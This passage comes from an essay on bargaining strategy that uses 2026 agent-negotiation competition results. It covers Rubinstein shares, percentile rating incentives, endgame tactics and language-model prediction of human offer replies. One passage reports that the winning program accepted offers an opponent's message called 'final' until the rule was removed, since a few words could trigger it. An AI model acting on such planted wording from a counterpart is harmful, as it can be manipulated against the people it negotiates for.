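Srivastava and Aqlan's estimates of what opponents would accept vary much less with patience than the Rubinstein division does. When a program with a discount factor of 0.95 faced another program, the opponent typically accepted about 51 percent of the pie if it lost nothing by waiting, and about 28 percent if its discount factor was 0.8. The Rubinstein division would give these opponents 100 percent and 17 percent. Greater patience therefore raised the acceptance threshold, as predicted, but by 23 percentage points instead of 83.

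To test their rules, Srivastava and Aqlan replayed 4,000 logged games from each of three periods in late August with different versions of the program. The opponents repeated their recorded offers. Where the logs did not show whether an opponent would have accepted a new offer, a statistical model supplied the reply. A version that used only equilibrium shares scored about 2,000 fewer rating points per game than the final version, but much of that gap depends on the statistical model. In replays where the logs determined every reply, the gap was between 418 and 678 points.

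A version that always proposed an even split and refused anything less until a known final round also did poorly, losing between 443 and 603 points in the same kind of replay. The final version opened with a demand near what the most successful tenth of earlier players had earned in the same situation, and lowered its demand in later rounds.

The replays are clearly limited because the recorded opponents cannot react to a different strategy. Srivastava and Aqlan compared one replay result with a live test and found an effect roughly twice as large in the replay. The direction of the losses is therefore more reliable than their size.

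### Rank instead of money

Rating points do not measure money. The competition compared each player's payoff with the payoffs of others who had played the same role under the same conditions, and then adjusted the resulting percentile for the strength of the opponent. Galat and Rizoiu (2026), in *How Far Can an Agent Push?*, give the formula for a single game:

rating = 2000 + 8000 × (percentile − 0.5)

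where the percentile runs from 0 to 1. One percentile point is therefore worth 80 rating points, so a loss of 418 to 678 points amounts to between five and eight and a half percentile points.

Scoring players by percentile can reward an offer that lowers their expected payoff. Suppose that 100 earlier players had Anna's role: 10 got nothing, 15 got 40, 50 got 50 and 25 got 60. If ties count as half, a payoff of 50 puts her at the 50th percentile, a payoff of 55 at the 75th, and nothing at the 5th. She can take 50 for certain, or ask for 55, which Ben has a 70 percent chance of accepting, and get nothing if he refuses. Asking for 55 raises her expected percentile from 50 to 54 but lowers her expected payoff from 50 to 38.5.

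| Anna's choice | Average money | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Take 50 for certain | 50 | 50 |
| Ask for 55 | 38.5 | 54 |

She should take the 50 if she wants money, but ask for 55 if she wants a high rating, because beating the many players who settled for half is worth more to her rating than the money she risks. Under percentile scoring, she has no reason to gamble on a very large share, since a payoff of 95 would rank no higher than one of 61.

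Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), whose program won the competition, point out in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* that neither the opponent's payoff nor the joint payoff counts towards the rating. Their program became firm in both its demands and its refusals. It asked for 55 percent of the pie in all 63 recorded cases where its opening rule applied. Anna also keeps 55 if she offers 45, the best offer in the experiment with 248 people, but the reason is different. In the experiment, 55 was about the most an opener could keep without many refusals, while in the competition it was also enough to beat the large group of players who split the pie evenly.

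A player who wants money rather than a high score can also have reason to hold out. In one group of the competition's games, where neither the horizon nor the opponent's patience was known, opponents accepted 83 percent of opening offers of exactly half the pie but only 61 percent of offers of 48 percent. At those rates, the smaller offer earns more on average if the opener expects to get more than about 44 percent of the original pie after a refusal. In the experiment, Anna could expect only 16 percent, because the second pie was smaller and might never arrive. A patient player in a game with no risk of breakdown can expect far more.

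Srivastava and Aqlan's live test fits this reasoning. A version that opened with an even split in every game, and also accepted low offers sooner, lost about 188 rating points per game. They kept the even-split opening only in situations where it had done better, and in all of those situations their own discount factor was 0.95 or lower.

### When the last mover did take almost everything

In the price negotiations, one tactic came very close to the theoretical result. When both sides' limits were known, Srivastava and Aqlan's program could wait until the next-to-last round and then make a counter-offer almost exactly at the opponent's limit. For example, if the seller would accept 80 and the buyer would pay up to 120, the program as buyer would offer slightly more than 80. After the program's rules became final, this tactic produced a deal in 216 of 246 attempts (88 percent), and the program's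 median share of the total gain in those deals was 99 percent. A negotiator with that success rate and that share can expect about 87 percent of the gain on average.

People usually refuse last offers of that kind, as they did with the equilibrium program that Kraus describes. But many opponents in the competition were programs, which can follow a simple rule to accept any gain in the last round, as the calculation assumes. Srivastava and Aqlan's own program had this rule in price negotiations, and so did an early version of the winning program. The reported success rate combines people and programs, so it does not show how often a person would accept.

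Waiting also carried no penalty in these price negotiations. The tactic does not require the opponent to think ahead, only to see that refusing the last offer means getting nothing.

The 246 attempts came from games that were still unsettled near the end and in which both limits were known, so they were not a random sample of negotiations. Against a person, or when the opponent's limit is only a guess, it is safer to offer the responder more. For bargaining over a pie, Srivastava and Aqlan set their minimum offers at 37 percent for people, 26 percent for programs and 32 percent when the opponent's type was hidden. They chose these figures by judgment, drawing on ultimatum experiments.

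### Getting usable estimates

The first step of the procedure, checking the deadline, was difficult in the competition. Some bargaining games had no stated limit, but Arnold (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE*, found that they ended near round 99 or 100. Arnold's program therefore treated round 90 as the start of the endgame and accepted any positive offer at round 97. For a time, the winning program accepted some offers because the opponent's message called them final. A later revision removed this rule because an opponent could trigger it with a few words.

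When both sides are patient, the equilibrium share also varies widely depending on whether the number of rounds is odd or even. Arnold therefore blended it with the Rubinstein share and gave the exact calculation most weight only near the deadline.

An opponent's chance of accepting an offer can change quickly. Galat and Rizoiu followed the same named opponents for 18 hours and saw their acceptance of near-equal offers fall from 45 to 33 percent. Their program weighted recent replies most heavily, halving an observation's weight every four hours. Competitors revise their programs constantly, and few other negotiators face such rapid change. Still, old data can mislead in any market where habits shift.

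A more detailed model of the opponent did not reliably help. Galat and Rizoiu tried to predict what would follow a refusal from the size of the refused offer. The model was trained on a period when opponents were becoming tougher, and it undervalued refusing. The program then asked for too little, accepted too readily and did about two percentile points worse, so they withdrew the model.

Arnold compared a program that estimated each opponent's patience during the game with a version that used fixed assumptions. Against 11 kinds of simulated opponent, the first averaged a bargaining score of 0.238 and the second 0.234. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games*, gave a program a detailed description of its opponent's behavior. Its bargaining results improved by 2.5 percentile points, but the margin of error included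 zero.

Average replies from many similar opponents are usually a better starting point than a guess about one person's character, because a single negotiation provides little evidence about an opponent. In Arnold's program, one surprising demand raised the estimate of the opponent's discount factor from 0.82 to 0.92 and turned a fair opening into a large concession. Arnold then limited how far one offer could move the estimate.

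The winning program contained a version of the procedure described here. One fitted model estimated the chance that an opponent would accept an offer, another estimated the payoff after a refusal, and the program could choose the offer with the highest expected value. In the final version, there was no situation for which both models had enough data, so the program always used its rules for making offers instead, and its victory is not evidence for the procedure. The best evidence comes from the program of Peled and colleagues, which used the full procedure against people.

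A negotiator with no records of similar bargains might ask a language model how people would reply to an offer. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested such predictions on 1,788 of people's decisions to accept or reject offers in the GLEE bargaining game. They compared "base" models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to give answers people approve of. The base model predicted the decisions better in 75 of 79 pairs.

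Models with further training predicted replies to the first offer better than their base versions in 61 of 93 pairs, but from the second round onwards the base versions did better in 82 pairs and worse in 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people keep closer to accepted norms before they have a history together, and that retaliation and reciprocity matter more afterwards.

Their measure was the correlation between the predicted chance of acceptance and the actual decisions. A model that ranks offers correctly can score well on it even if it overstates every chance by 20 percentage points. Anna needs accurate chances, because an error of that size could make an offer of 40 look better than one of 45. She would have to check a model's predictions against at least some real replies before using them to choose an offer.
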